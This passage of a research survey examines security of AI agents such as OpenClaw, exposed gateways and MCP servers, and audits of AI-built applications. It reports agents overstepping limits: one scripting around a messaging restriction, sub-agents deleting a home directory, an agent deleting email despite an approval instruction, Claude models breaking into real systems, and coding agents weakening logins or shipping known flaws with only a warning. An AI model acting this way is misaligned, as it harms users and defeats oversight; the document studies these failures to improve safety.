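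These four cases are also a biased sample, since they are well known because something went wrong. They leave out makers who blamed developers but fixed the default quickly, and makers who blamed nobody and did nothing. They do show that a maker may reject a safer default because it holds developers responsible, and that makers who hold developers responsible sometimes improve the product anyway. To estimate how much blaming developers delays a fix, a researcher would need many similar reports about unsafe defaults, including each maker's first response, how many existing programs the change would break and how long the maker took to ship it.

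## Scans and audits of deployed agents and AI-built applications

Internet scans are less selective than case histories because they count every copy of a program that responds, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Several security companies scanned for OpenClaw in early 2026 and disagreed about how many copies were exposed and whether the program or its owners had exposed them.

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, which connects the agent to its owner's accounts and chat apps. It also provides a control panel that opens in a browser. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use whatever the agent can use, including email, files and saved passwords.

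### How many copies were exposed

Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of exposed copies of OpenClaw rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. It found them by the title of the control panel's web page, searching for the program's two older names but not for "OpenClaw Control", which was a day old. Three days later, the security company Hunt.io searched for all three titles and found the new one on only 8.8% of panels (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026), so the omission can't have changed Censys' total much.

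Other researchers used different methods. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted every distinct copy that the security company Bitsight saw over 13 days, which raises the total by including copies that were online only briefly. But Bitsight scanned only OpenClaw's default port, 18789, where Hunt.io found 47.3% of the panels. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* identified copies by the small icon that the panel shows in a browser tab.

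Some of the later counts are available only second-hand, from Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), from longform.social and from *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents. The latest count is in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios report on Censys data.

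| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | About 17,500 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | More than 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 |
| October | Censys, in ClawBeat | More than 54,000 |

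SecurityScorecard found 24,034 exposed copies of OpenClaw by searching by page title and, within a day, 40,214 by searching by icon. It presented the increase as growth, but some of it may be due to the change in method. The 40,214 copies shared 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's breakdown by hosting provider adds up to 156%, so its finer details call for caution.

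Constantinescu calls the 135,000 figure a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, but new installations could hardly have tripled the total that fast. SecurityScorecard's updated report lists 42,900 addresses, so the 135,000 may include several copies at the same address. The 500,000 figure is about eight times Censys' count from around the same date, and timing can't explain a gap that large.

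Censys' own counts, the best guide to the trend, fell by about 14% between March and October, though Censys may not have counted the same way both times. Meanwhile, the number of exposed systems running any of 44 AI products rose from about 164,000 to nearly 268,000 in nine months. The most common product was n8n, a tool for automating tasks, and about two thirds of its exposed copies had critical flaws.

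Nobody knows how many copies there are in total, so none of these counts can show what proportion of owners exposed their agent. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's head of threat research says that scans for a flaw usually find fewer vulnerable systems over time, but that this count kept rising because more people were adopting OpenClaw. The early rise therefore isn't evidence that owners were becoming more careless.

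Censys found that most exposed copies of OpenClaw still required a token, which is a long password. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found over 900 gateways with no login. That is roughly 4% of Censys' January count, though the two figures come from different scans. The rate is close to the one for JupyterLab in the 2022 scan by Karl and colleagues.

### Did OpenClaw listen to the internet by default?

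A program that listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts them from every network the computer is connected to, which on a rented server usually includes the internet.

SecurityScorecard wrote that OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 (all network interfaces) "out of the box" and blamed this default for the exposures. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) repeated the claim. Censys wrote that OpenClaw listened locally by default and that some owners had chosen to put it on the internet, which would make owners more responsible than if the exposures came from a design failure, as in SecurityScorecard's account.

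*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked the claim against OpenClaw's code and found that whether it is true depends on how someone installed the program. Two pages of OpenClaw's documentation, *Network exposure* and *Security*, describe the same difference between installation methods in later versions.

| | Before the name OpenClaw | Version 2026.2.6-3, February | Documentation, October |
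|---|---|---|---|
| Installed directly on a computer | Local only, according to Censys | Local only | Local only |
| Run in a Docker container | Unclear | All networks | All networks |
| Login for connections from other machines | Owner could turn it off | Required | Required |

SecurityScorecard was therefore wrong about direct installations of the version that was current when it published, but right about containers. However, older versions may have been more permissive, according to the analysis, and 78% of the panels SecurityScorecard examined still had one of the older names. According to release notes that Cruz quotes, owners of those versions could run the gateway without a login.

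SecurityScorecard doesn't report how many of the 40,214 copies ran in containers, so we can't tell how many were exposed by the default setting and how many by their owners. Hunt.io found that 98.6% of a sample of 2,500 addresses belonged to cloud and hosting companies, and concluded that most owners had deliberately installed OpenClaw on a server. But an owner can do that without realising that strangers can reach the control panel. Home computers would also be rare in such a sample anyway, because most are behind a router that blocks incoming connections.

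Other weaknesses had nothing to do with this setting. One flaw let an attacker take over an agent by getting its owner to click a malicious link, even if the gateway listened only locally. The developers fixed it on 29 January. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories against the program between 31 January and 15 April. Owners can install updates, but they can't be blamed for flaws in the code. The analysis that corrected SecurityScorecard says none of the 59 outside claims it reviewed was exploitable in the code at the time. That looks optimistic given the 470 advisories.

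### How a local-only agent ends up on the internet

Docker runs a program in a container, an isolated environment with its own internal network. This isolation can protect the rest of the computer, but it changes what "local" means. Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw in a container and keeps the local-only setting:

1. Inside the container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container and not to the computer. The gateway accepts connections only from programs in the same container.
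2. The owner opens the control panel in a browser on that computer. Docker passes the request into the container from outside, where the gateway isn't listening, so the page doesn't load.
3. The owner changes the setting to 0.0.0.0, and the gateway now accepts requests from outside the container.
4. The owner must also tell Docker which port to open on the computer. There are two ways to write this:

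```
-p 18789:18789              open to other machines
-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789    open to this computer only
```

5. The page loads with either line. If the computer is a rented server with a public address, the shorter line also lets the internet reach the gateway.

A firewall may not prevent this. OpenClaw's documentation warns that traffic to a container goes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so a port may stay open even after the owner blocks it with an ordinary firewall rule.

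The change in step 3 is necessary, so OpenClaw now makes it automatically when it detects a container. Combining it with the shorter line in step 4 creates the danger. As with PyCrypto's weak encryption, the obvious test (here, checking whether the page loads) gives the same result for the safe and unsafe versions.

Cruz described a similar sequence for people who install OpenClaw directly on a rented server. During setup, owners who want to reach their agent from anywhere set the gateway to listen on all networks. Their browser then displays an error because the connection isn't encrypted. The recommended fixes in the error message are to use Tailscale, a private networking service, or to open the page on the server itself. The message also includes a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that gets around the error by turning off one of the checks.

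Some owners turned that setting on. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. Every request then appeared to come from the gateway's own computer, so the gateway might not ask for a login. Owners who had to set a token could use the single letter "a".

Cruz blames both the users and the design. He writes that people click through "next, next, next, finish" past an explicit warning, and calls some of them lazy. But he also describes people following an error message that names the unsafe setting. Many had also watched online influencers recommend running OpenClaw on a cloud server. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had warned that "most non-techies should not install this", but the warning did little for people who had already installed it.

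OpenClaw has since closed several of these routes. According to its documentation, setup now generates a token, and the gateway rejects blank tokens and example tokens copied from the manual. It also refuses requests from a proxy that the owner hasn't registered; it used to treat those requests as local. The documented checks apparently still allow a one-letter token, although a separate audit command warns about any token shorter than 24 characters. These changes could have contributed to the lower count in October, but so could declining interest in the program.

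### MCP servers without a login

An agent may also depend on MCP servers that other people run. Two 2026 studies measured how many MCP servers on the internet require a login.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 possible addresses from search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 replied as working MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one false match. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets people grant a program access to a service without giving it their password.

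In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources four times in July, confirmed 640 servers, and tested 414 of them for flaws. He reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth and later calls these "unauthenticated", which is a mistake because many used a token or key.

| | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Padilla, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
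| No login of any kind | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464, in one scan |

Padilla did not test servers that rejected all his opening requests, which probably made the tested group look less secure. His figure for servers with no login comes from a larger group, so between a quarter and two fifths is a better estimate of the share of servers that anyone can use.

Some of those servers are meant to be public or contain nothing of value. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled the open ones and found mostly tests and demonstrations, but one was a company's server meant for internal use. Anyone who found it could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. Padilla also found 687 tools across the 640 servers that were described as able to run commands on the server's computer and required no login. He identified them by their names and descriptions, so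 some may do less than described.

Servers that use OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. But the researchers had started with 2,428 OAuth servers and removed duplicates and those they could not test. The removed servers included 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have been better protected.

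Padilla argues that blaming individual developers "mischaracterizes the root cause". The designers of MCP first intended it for programs on the same computer, where the operating system controls access. They added connections over the internet later, and the official starter command still produces a server with no login. Zhou and colleagues describe the same history, in which the first specification, in November 2024, required no login and the designers adopted OAuth the following March. This supports the claim that the design is the root cause, but neither study tested it by comparing servers built with the starter command to servers built with a tool that requires a login.

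The owners of these servers are also hard to warn. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. He takes this as evidence that people deploy them without a security review, though it could equally reflect test copies and hosting services that shut down idle programs. Only 22% of the servers with critical flaws disappeared, compared with 44% of the rest. Padilla suggests that people depend on the servers with critical flaws for real work.

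### An audit of 200 vibe-coded applications

Scans can detect a missing login but few mistakes inside an application. To look for such mistakes, Deng and colleagues examined the code of applications written almost entirely by AI agents. They searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and by Lovable. They kept projects in which AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of both the contributions and the lines of code. That left 9,041 projects, of which 984 were web applications already online. The researchers chose 200 of these web applications at random.

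Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates, the researchers used another agent to check whether each flaw was exploitable, partly by sending harmless requests to the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining flaws and confirmed 1,186, rating about two thirds of them as high or critical severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one confirmed flaw. In 64% of the applications, some people could see or do things they should not have been able to.

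The auditors were AI tools, and one of them, Claude Code, was checking its own work. However, two outside researchers independently reviewed 20 of the projects and found nothing that the audit had missed. The sample is a bigger limitation because it includes only public code, which leaves out companies that keep their code private and may review it more thoroughly. Some of the 200 sites may also have had almost no users who could be harmed.

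Deng and colleagues then studied the code, its history and its comments to work out how each flaw arose.

| How the flaw arose | Example | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the rule | A page displays text from another site without making it safe | 658 (55.5%) |
| The agent designed for a demonstration | Access tokens stored in an encoding that anyone can reverse | 174 (14.7%) |
| The agent added protection in only one place | A new check that leaves 11 older functions open | 110 (9.3%) |
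| A repair weakened security | A way around the login, added to get past an error | 100 (8.4%) |
| The agent left a step to the user | Database backups that the user has to keep private | 72 (6.1%) |
| The agent forgot an unfinished task | A login that never checks the password | 50 (4.2%) |
| The agent relied on something invented | An encryption function that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) |
| The instructions were unsafe | A note telling the agent to hide a key with a simple letter-shifting cipher | 9 (0.8%) |

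The largest group is rules that an experienced programmer would follow without being told. As in the row-level security example, someone who asks for a page of customers' orders doesn't usually say who may see them, and the page works even if it doesn't check. The students in the password-storage experiments also failed to follow unstated rules.

Fewer steps are left to users, but these show most clearly how a tool's omission can become a user error. In one project, the agent wrote code that saved copies of the database, including email addresses and scrambled passwords, in the project's folder. The user was expected to exclude these copies before publishing the code, but published everything. A professional would probably have known about the list of files to exclude from publication, but vibe-coding companies sell their tools to people who don't know about it.

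By this count, unsafe instructions and missed steps account for under 7% of the flaws. That understates the users' part, because Deng and colleagues could see an instruction only if someone had saved it in the project. Some of the 658 flaws may have followed from unrecorded requests. The labels also involve judgement, since a critic could blame the same 658 flaws on users not knowing what to ask for. Whitten and Tygar's standard, which judges security software by how well it works for the people expected to use it, favours the researchers' reading.

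According to Deng and colleagues, the agent does most of the design and programming, but the tools' makers still leave security review and maintenance to users who often can't do either.

### Would people have written safer applications?

The audit had no comparison group of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that tracks flaws in web applications, which found broken access control in 3.74% of applications. The researchers rule out comparing this with the 64% for vibe-coded applications, which is 17 times higher, because the methods differ too much. Four AI audits followed by manual checks will find many flaws that routine testing misses.

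Human-written code has also done badly when researchers examined it closely, as with the Android apps that misused cryptography and the freelancers' first attempts at password storage. Neither result is directly comparable with the 91%, but together they make it doubtful that an ordinary freelancer would have produced a flawless application.

A fair test would give the same brief to freelancers and to beginners using an agent, then audit both sets of applications the same way. Deng and colleagues replayed some of the original tasks under different conditions, but only with AI agents.

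Without vibe coding, however, many beginners would use a ready-made service or have no application. Vibe coding could therefore increase the number of insecure applications even if each one is as safe as a freelancer's. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. If 11% went online, as in the researchers' collection, and 91% of those had a flaw, that would add about 10,000 flawed applications a day. The true number could be much lower, because the researchers had filtered out trivial projects, which people may be less likely to put online.

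### Experts make these mistakes too

Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 programs that use AI agents to break into computers. Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026) puts the number of exposed copies at about 4,200. This could suggest that inexperience isn't the main cause of exposed agents, since people who run hacking tools might be expected to know that others scan the internet. But Shadowserver points out that these programs reduce the expertise an attacker needs, so some of the owners may be beginners.

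Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. As in the Amazon outage, a wrong setting gave an agent access that nobody intended it to have. The people who run such tests know far more about security than a typical hobbyist, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the mistake.

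## What agent builders say about security

A scan can find an agent that its owner left open, but it can't show whether the owner knew or cared. To find out, researchers have read what owners write on Reddit and interviewed professional developers.

### Problems and advice on the OpenClaw forums

For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw, written between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might be about security, and the researchers read these and kept 162. They also examined 358 issues (public reports of bugs and other problems) with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub project, and kept 180.

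The 162 posts are less than 1% of the total. To check whether the models had missed any, the researchers read 200 posts that both had rejected and found nothing relevant. With a sample that small, the models could still have missed about 350 relevant posts, but even then only about 2% of all posts would describe a concrete security problem. The other users were not necessarily safe or indifferent, since someone with an exposed agent may not know there is anything to report.

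The 342 posts and issues described 521 weaknesses. Poor access control was the most common (35.3%), followed by exposed private data (18.4%) and injection (16.7%), which includes prompt injection. One user had connected OpenClaw to two chat apps and complained that it sent messages without permission. Another user's agent repeated a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Akhond and colleagues did not check whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

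They also looked at the 1,787 comments under the 162 posts and found 543 pieces of specific advice.

| Advice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% | Give it a GitHub token that only lets it propose changes |
| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitor it | 14% | Record its actions so people can check them afterwards |
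| Be wary of add-ons | 12% | Write your own instead of installing a stranger's |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Keep real ones out of experiments |
| Require approval | 10% | Have the agent ask before it changes anything |
| Restrict network access | 10% | Keep the control panel off the public internet |

Most of this is good advice, so at least some people on the forums understand the risks. But the people who answer questions probably know more than the people who ask them, and the study can't show whether anyone followed the advice. Akhond and colleagues think users repeat the advice because OpenClaw's safeguards are missing or weak. That is plausible, although people also recommend features that a product already has.

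Much of the advice also requires skill. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe three barriers. Users may not know about a risk, may not know how to reduce it, or may know how but be unable to. Telling a beginner to use a read-only container removes the second barrier but not the third. The paper bases its argument partly on Whitten and Tygar's 1999 encryption experiment and does not measure how many OpenClaw users face each barrier.

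### What users let an agent do

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what users care about, including but not limited to security, when they hand work to OpenClaw. They used a language model to select first-hand accounts from 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments dated 31 January to 26 April 2026, and to label each account with the main value at stake. This left 73,093 posts for analysis.

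Users wrote most often about autonomy (19.9%) and dependability (19.8%), followed by affordability (14.0%). Security, privacy and other values about what the agent may access made up about 10%. This is higher than the share in the other study because Ma and colleagues counted worries as well as concrete problems. It may still be too low because each post got only one label, so a complaint about cost that also mentioned security would count only as cost. They checked the labels on 400 posts, but had used the same posts to refine their definitions, so the accuracy of the other labels is uncertain.

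Some users kept giving their agents more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card. Others set limits beforehand, such as by running OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. Users who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. Users also got the independence they wanted from agents more often than the limits they wanted on access. They got what they valued in 77.3% of posts about what the agent did on its own, but in only 44.4% of posts about what it could reach.

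Of the 44,767 posts that described a result of using the agent, 6,955 were mainly about cost and only 1,026 were mainly about risk. One user discovered that the agent was using a paid model 48 times a day just to check whether it had anything to do. Saving money can make an agent less safe. *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces OpenClaw's installation warning, which recommends the strongest available model for any agent that can use tools or read mail from strangers. A user who switches to a cheaper model may be ignoring that advice without realising it.

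Requests for approval annoyed some users. One wanted the computer to stop asking permission for things they had already told the agent to do, and wrote, "I feel like I haven't set things up correctly." That user blamed themselves for a badly timed request. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine where the approval window never appeared. People seemed happier with a fixed rule, such as "nothing sends without a human". But the complaints weren't typical, since users got what they wanted in 67.7% of the posts about human oversight.

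### Developers who knew the risks

Professional developers should find it easier to recognise a security problem. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 of them about security and AI coding assistants, then watched 14 do a programming task with an assistant. The instructions did not mention security. Although the developers had just spent an interview discussing the subject, none of them mentioned it in their first prompt. (Another passage in the paper puts this at 12 of the 14.)

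Only two participants caught a security problem that the instructions had not pointed out. One saw that the assistant's code for updating a profile trusted whatever user ID the visitor sent, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other fixed a bug and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant described an attack he had not considered. Neither was among the most senior people in the study, but two cases are too few to show that experience makes no difference.

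Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead developers to address security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. Their interviews fit that description, but they had no comparison group working without AI. The students and freelancers in the earlier password experiments also tended to leave out security unless someone asked for it. Those experiments predate today's assistants, so the habit may too. One participant also said he was satisfied with the code for the study but would not be satisfied with it at work.

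The developers mostly held themselves responsible for what the assistant wrote. One compared it to a junior colleague whose work he had to check, and another admitted he had become lazy. When discussing what people should share with an assistant, the developer who caught the profile flaw said that "security vulnerabilities come from people, not from the tools", which is close to the user-error framing. A fourth blamed executives for pushing AI without understanding its problems. Without formal guidance from their employers, several had invented their own precautions, such as removing an agent's permission to write files or approving changes one at a time.

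Reviewing code is a weak safeguard if there is too much to read. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 professionals who build software engineering agents. One described changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines and said, "People have started to give up." Another knew of a "landmine" in AI-generated code but felt they had to carry on.

Some of these builders also knowingly left out safeguards that might make an agent less effective. One said everyone knew this was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Interviewees described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got around a restriction on sending messages, and another whose thousands of sub-agents lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In a follow-up survey of 80 builders, 80.8% thought it effective to enforce the most important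 limits outside the prompt, for example by blocking a forbidden action before the agent carries it out.

These accounts suggest that confusing design doesn't explain every failure. Skipping a safeguard despite seeing a serious risk is closer to what a just culture calls recklessness than to an honest mistake. The threat of blame could also deter a builder who does this. But an employer that rewards speed shares the responsibility.

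### Hobbyists and startups

In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, the developer U-Zyn Chua guesses that most of the enthusiasm comes from people with enough technical skill to install OpenClaw but not enough to manage it properly. This is one person's impression, but it fits the forum posts. Hobbyists pay for the model themselves and work in their spare time. One who installed OpenClaw successfully still called the process "annoying as hell". An hour spent isolating the agent leaves an hour less for the project, and no customer will ask whether they did it.

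When a hobbyist's agent fails, the hobbyist usually suffers first, by losing emails or getting a large bill. But the failure can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as friends who wrote to the owner. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that someone who gets into an exposed control panel could read months of private messages and impersonate the owner to their contacts (Krebs on Security, 2026).

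A startup may put its customers' data at risk from the first day. It can hire a security expert, but it may have only a few months of money left and a product to finish. It also has a reason to take care that a hobbyist doesn't, because losing one large customer after a break-in could ruin it. Little is known about how founders weigh these pressures. Only one of the 20 builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed worked at a startup, while 15 worked at large technology companies, and the researchers doubt that their findings apply to smaller firms. Bappy and colleagues chose not to record where people worked. Neither Reddit study separates hobby projects from businesses, though one user in the larger study was considering OpenClaw for work and was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

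The closest evidence on startups comes from Lovable's handling of access rules and the freelancers' work for the supposed photo-sharing startup, but neither case shows what a founder knew or could afford. Interviews with founders would need to cover who reviews the agent's permissions, what customers ask about security, and who would pay for the damage from a break-in.

A hobby project can also gain users before anyone decides to start a business. Matt Schlicht told an OpenClaw agent to build Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and said he had not written any of the code. Krebs on Security reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. Akhond and colleagues cite a news report that the security firm Wiz found a major flaw in Moltbook.

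### Warnings to stay away

OpenClaw's installation message is a fair warning because it describes the danger and helps people decide what to do about it, without mocking anyone as foolish. It calls the program a hobby project with rough edges and explains that a bad prompt can trick the agent. It then says, "If you're not comfortable with basic security and access control, don't run Openclaw." It also suggests getting help from someone experienced, lists precautions and gives a command for checking the setup.

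*Before You Install OpenClaw Read This First*, a post in an online community, quotes a blunter warning from one of OpenClaw's maintainers on the chat service Discord. The maintainer wrote that OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely" if you don't understand how to run a command line. The warning is about skill and danger, not stupidity, though it may sound dismissive. Knowing how to run a command line is also too lenient a test, because someone can type a Docker command without trouble and still open the agent to the internet.

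OpenClaw's own advertising worked against these warnings. Ahmed (2026) notes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the first sentence of its website describes a product that "clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar". Someone who wants help with email has little reason to think the product is meant for people who understand access control.

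Some of the harshest criticism was of the product. Security Boulevard's *The 'Absolute Nightmare' in Your DMs* (2026) quotes analysts who advised, "Kill it with fire." O'Reilly argued in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* that agents remove security boundaries "by design", because they need access to files and passwords to be useful. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's developers were trying to keep users alert, but that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems. Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, compared OpenClaw to "bad idea jeans", an old television comedy sketch, and the comparison mocks the people who adopt the software as well as the software itself.

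### The reaction to the deleted emails

Summer Yue's post about her agent deleting her email got nearly 10 million views, and much of the coverage mocked the contrast with her job in AI safety at Meta. Futurism's *Safety Last* made the joke in its title. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way That AI Can Just Delete Your Stuff* treated the incident as a lesson for her. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* held her responsible with the word "Allows", although she had told the agent to wait for her approval.

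The phrase "rookie mistake" came from a programmer, who asked Meta's safety director whether she had been testing the agent's safeguards on purpose or had made "a rookie mistake". She chose the second, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports. Both options attributed the incident to something she had done and left out the possibility that the agent was at fault for losing an instruction to wait when its memory filled up.

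Ridicule and useful advice often came from the same sources. Krebs on Security saw nothing wrong with "a little schadenfreude", but then quoted James Wilson, a technology editor, who recommended running such agents in a virtual machine on an isolated network. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* presents as a warning Elon Musk's remark about people who give OpenClaw full control of their computers. Tom's Hardware wrote "We've all been there" and praised Yue for admitting the mistake.

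Other observers blamed the software. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident database, calls the event a malfunction. At a technology fair in Barcelona, Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, said that if Meta's head of AI safety was having problems, people should ask how rigorously anyone had tested these systems. She also criticised companies that escape responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it", so she was not blaming the software alone.

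The Daily Star reported that the agent apologised and saved a rule in its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but the model can still fail to follow it. Josh Devon, who commented on the Krebs article, wanted separate software to block forbidden actions whatever the agent decided, and had helped release a tool for this purpose.

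Yue is a poor example of how people treat beginners, because the joke depended on her being an expert. The crudest insults under the Krebs article were also aimed at prominent people. One reader called OpenClaw's creator a "clown", and another suggested that Schlicht was a "moron". A beginner who reads such comments might become more careful, or might decide never to ask a question there. Yue's openness may have had the opposite effect. *Before You Install OpenClaw Read This First* cited her case to warn that if it could happen to her, it could happen to anyone.

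No study described here links how people treated a builder to what that builder did next. Akhond and colleagues excluded jokes when they collected advice, so their data can't show how common mockery is. Ma and colleagues recorded what users said about their agents, not how others replied. Research on shame at work gives some reason to expect that mockery would discourage questions, but it may not apply to hobbyists, who can leave a forum far more easily than employees can leave a job.

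As a first test, researchers could search Reddit's archives for people asking their first security question, compare those who were ridiculed with those who were helped, and see who posted again and whether they later described a safer setup. They would have to compare similar questions, because reckless-sounding ones are likely to attract more ridicule and may come from people who would have ignored good advice anyway. Silence would also be hard to interpret, since someone who never posts again may have felt humiliated, fixed the problem or uninstalled the agent.

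## Experiments on making AI-assisted building safer

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat a task from the same starting point as often as they like, so remedies for insecure code are easier to test on agents than on people. Deng and colleagues used this approach on 70 of the 1,186 flaws from their audit of vibe-coded applications. They drew the flaws at random from those they could reconstruct, covering every cause in the audit except invented functions, which are hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project's code to before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

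In the baseline condition, the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, and received a short request like one a beginner might write. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing. No request revealed the relevant security rule. With three repeats of every combination, the experiment had 1,680 runs.

| Condition | Flaw returned (of 210 runs) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Request for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
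| Security-hardened agent set-up | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The hardened set-up gave the agent a "skill", a reusable set of security instructions. This set-up more than halved the number of flaws that returned, and so did asking for production-ready code. That request helped most with rules that nobody had stated, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16.

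Deng and colleagues are too generous in concluding that nearly all the conditions helped. Asking for well-structured code prevented only six flaws in 210 runs, and asking for a self-review prevented only four, which could easily be chance. Three identical runs also gave differing results in 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, so a builder who tries a new prompt once can't tell whether it helped.

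Every task in the experiment had already produced a flaw, so the 25.7% baseline isn't the share of new features that contain one. The researchers also checked only for the original flaw, so a run that avoided it may have introduced another.

### Detailed instructions and stronger models

Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' working records that detailed technical instructions made the agent follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. For example, an agent asked for a page of customer orders may add a login check without being told to. If the builder instead specifies the database query, the page's address and the layout, the agent may build exactly that and leave out the login check.

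This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding the missing security rule to the detailed instructions. A security-minded professional would probably have included the rule. The result is a reason for beginners to be careful about copying technical-sounding prompts they don't fully understand, but it is weak evidence against precise specifications in general.

Moving from the weaker model to the baseline model helped considerably, but moving to the stronger model did not. The stronger model chose an insecure shortcut to get a demonstration or a repair working in 20 of 69 runs, compared with 26 for the baseline. It did slightly worse on requirements that someone had forgotten or not recognised (35 of 141, compared with 28). Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. All three models belong to the same generation, so the experiment can't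 show how later models would perform.

Better knowledge would not have prevented all the failures. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent named the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. That may be enough for a programmer who reads the code, but a vibe coder may never see it.

### A fixed paragraph about security

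Human programmers were more likely to try to write secure code when a client asked for it. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a similar request on two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent built 100 web applications twice, once from a specification alone and once with the same paragraph of security requirements added. The requirements included hashed passwords, secure cookies and rules that restrict people to their own data. Automatic scanners then checked all 400 applications.

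| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Direct dependencies per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| High-severity warnings about dependencies | 198 | 344 |

After adjusting for differences between the applications, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced findings by 35%, with about the same reduction for both agents. But it also roughly doubled the number of dependencies, which are packages of other people's code.

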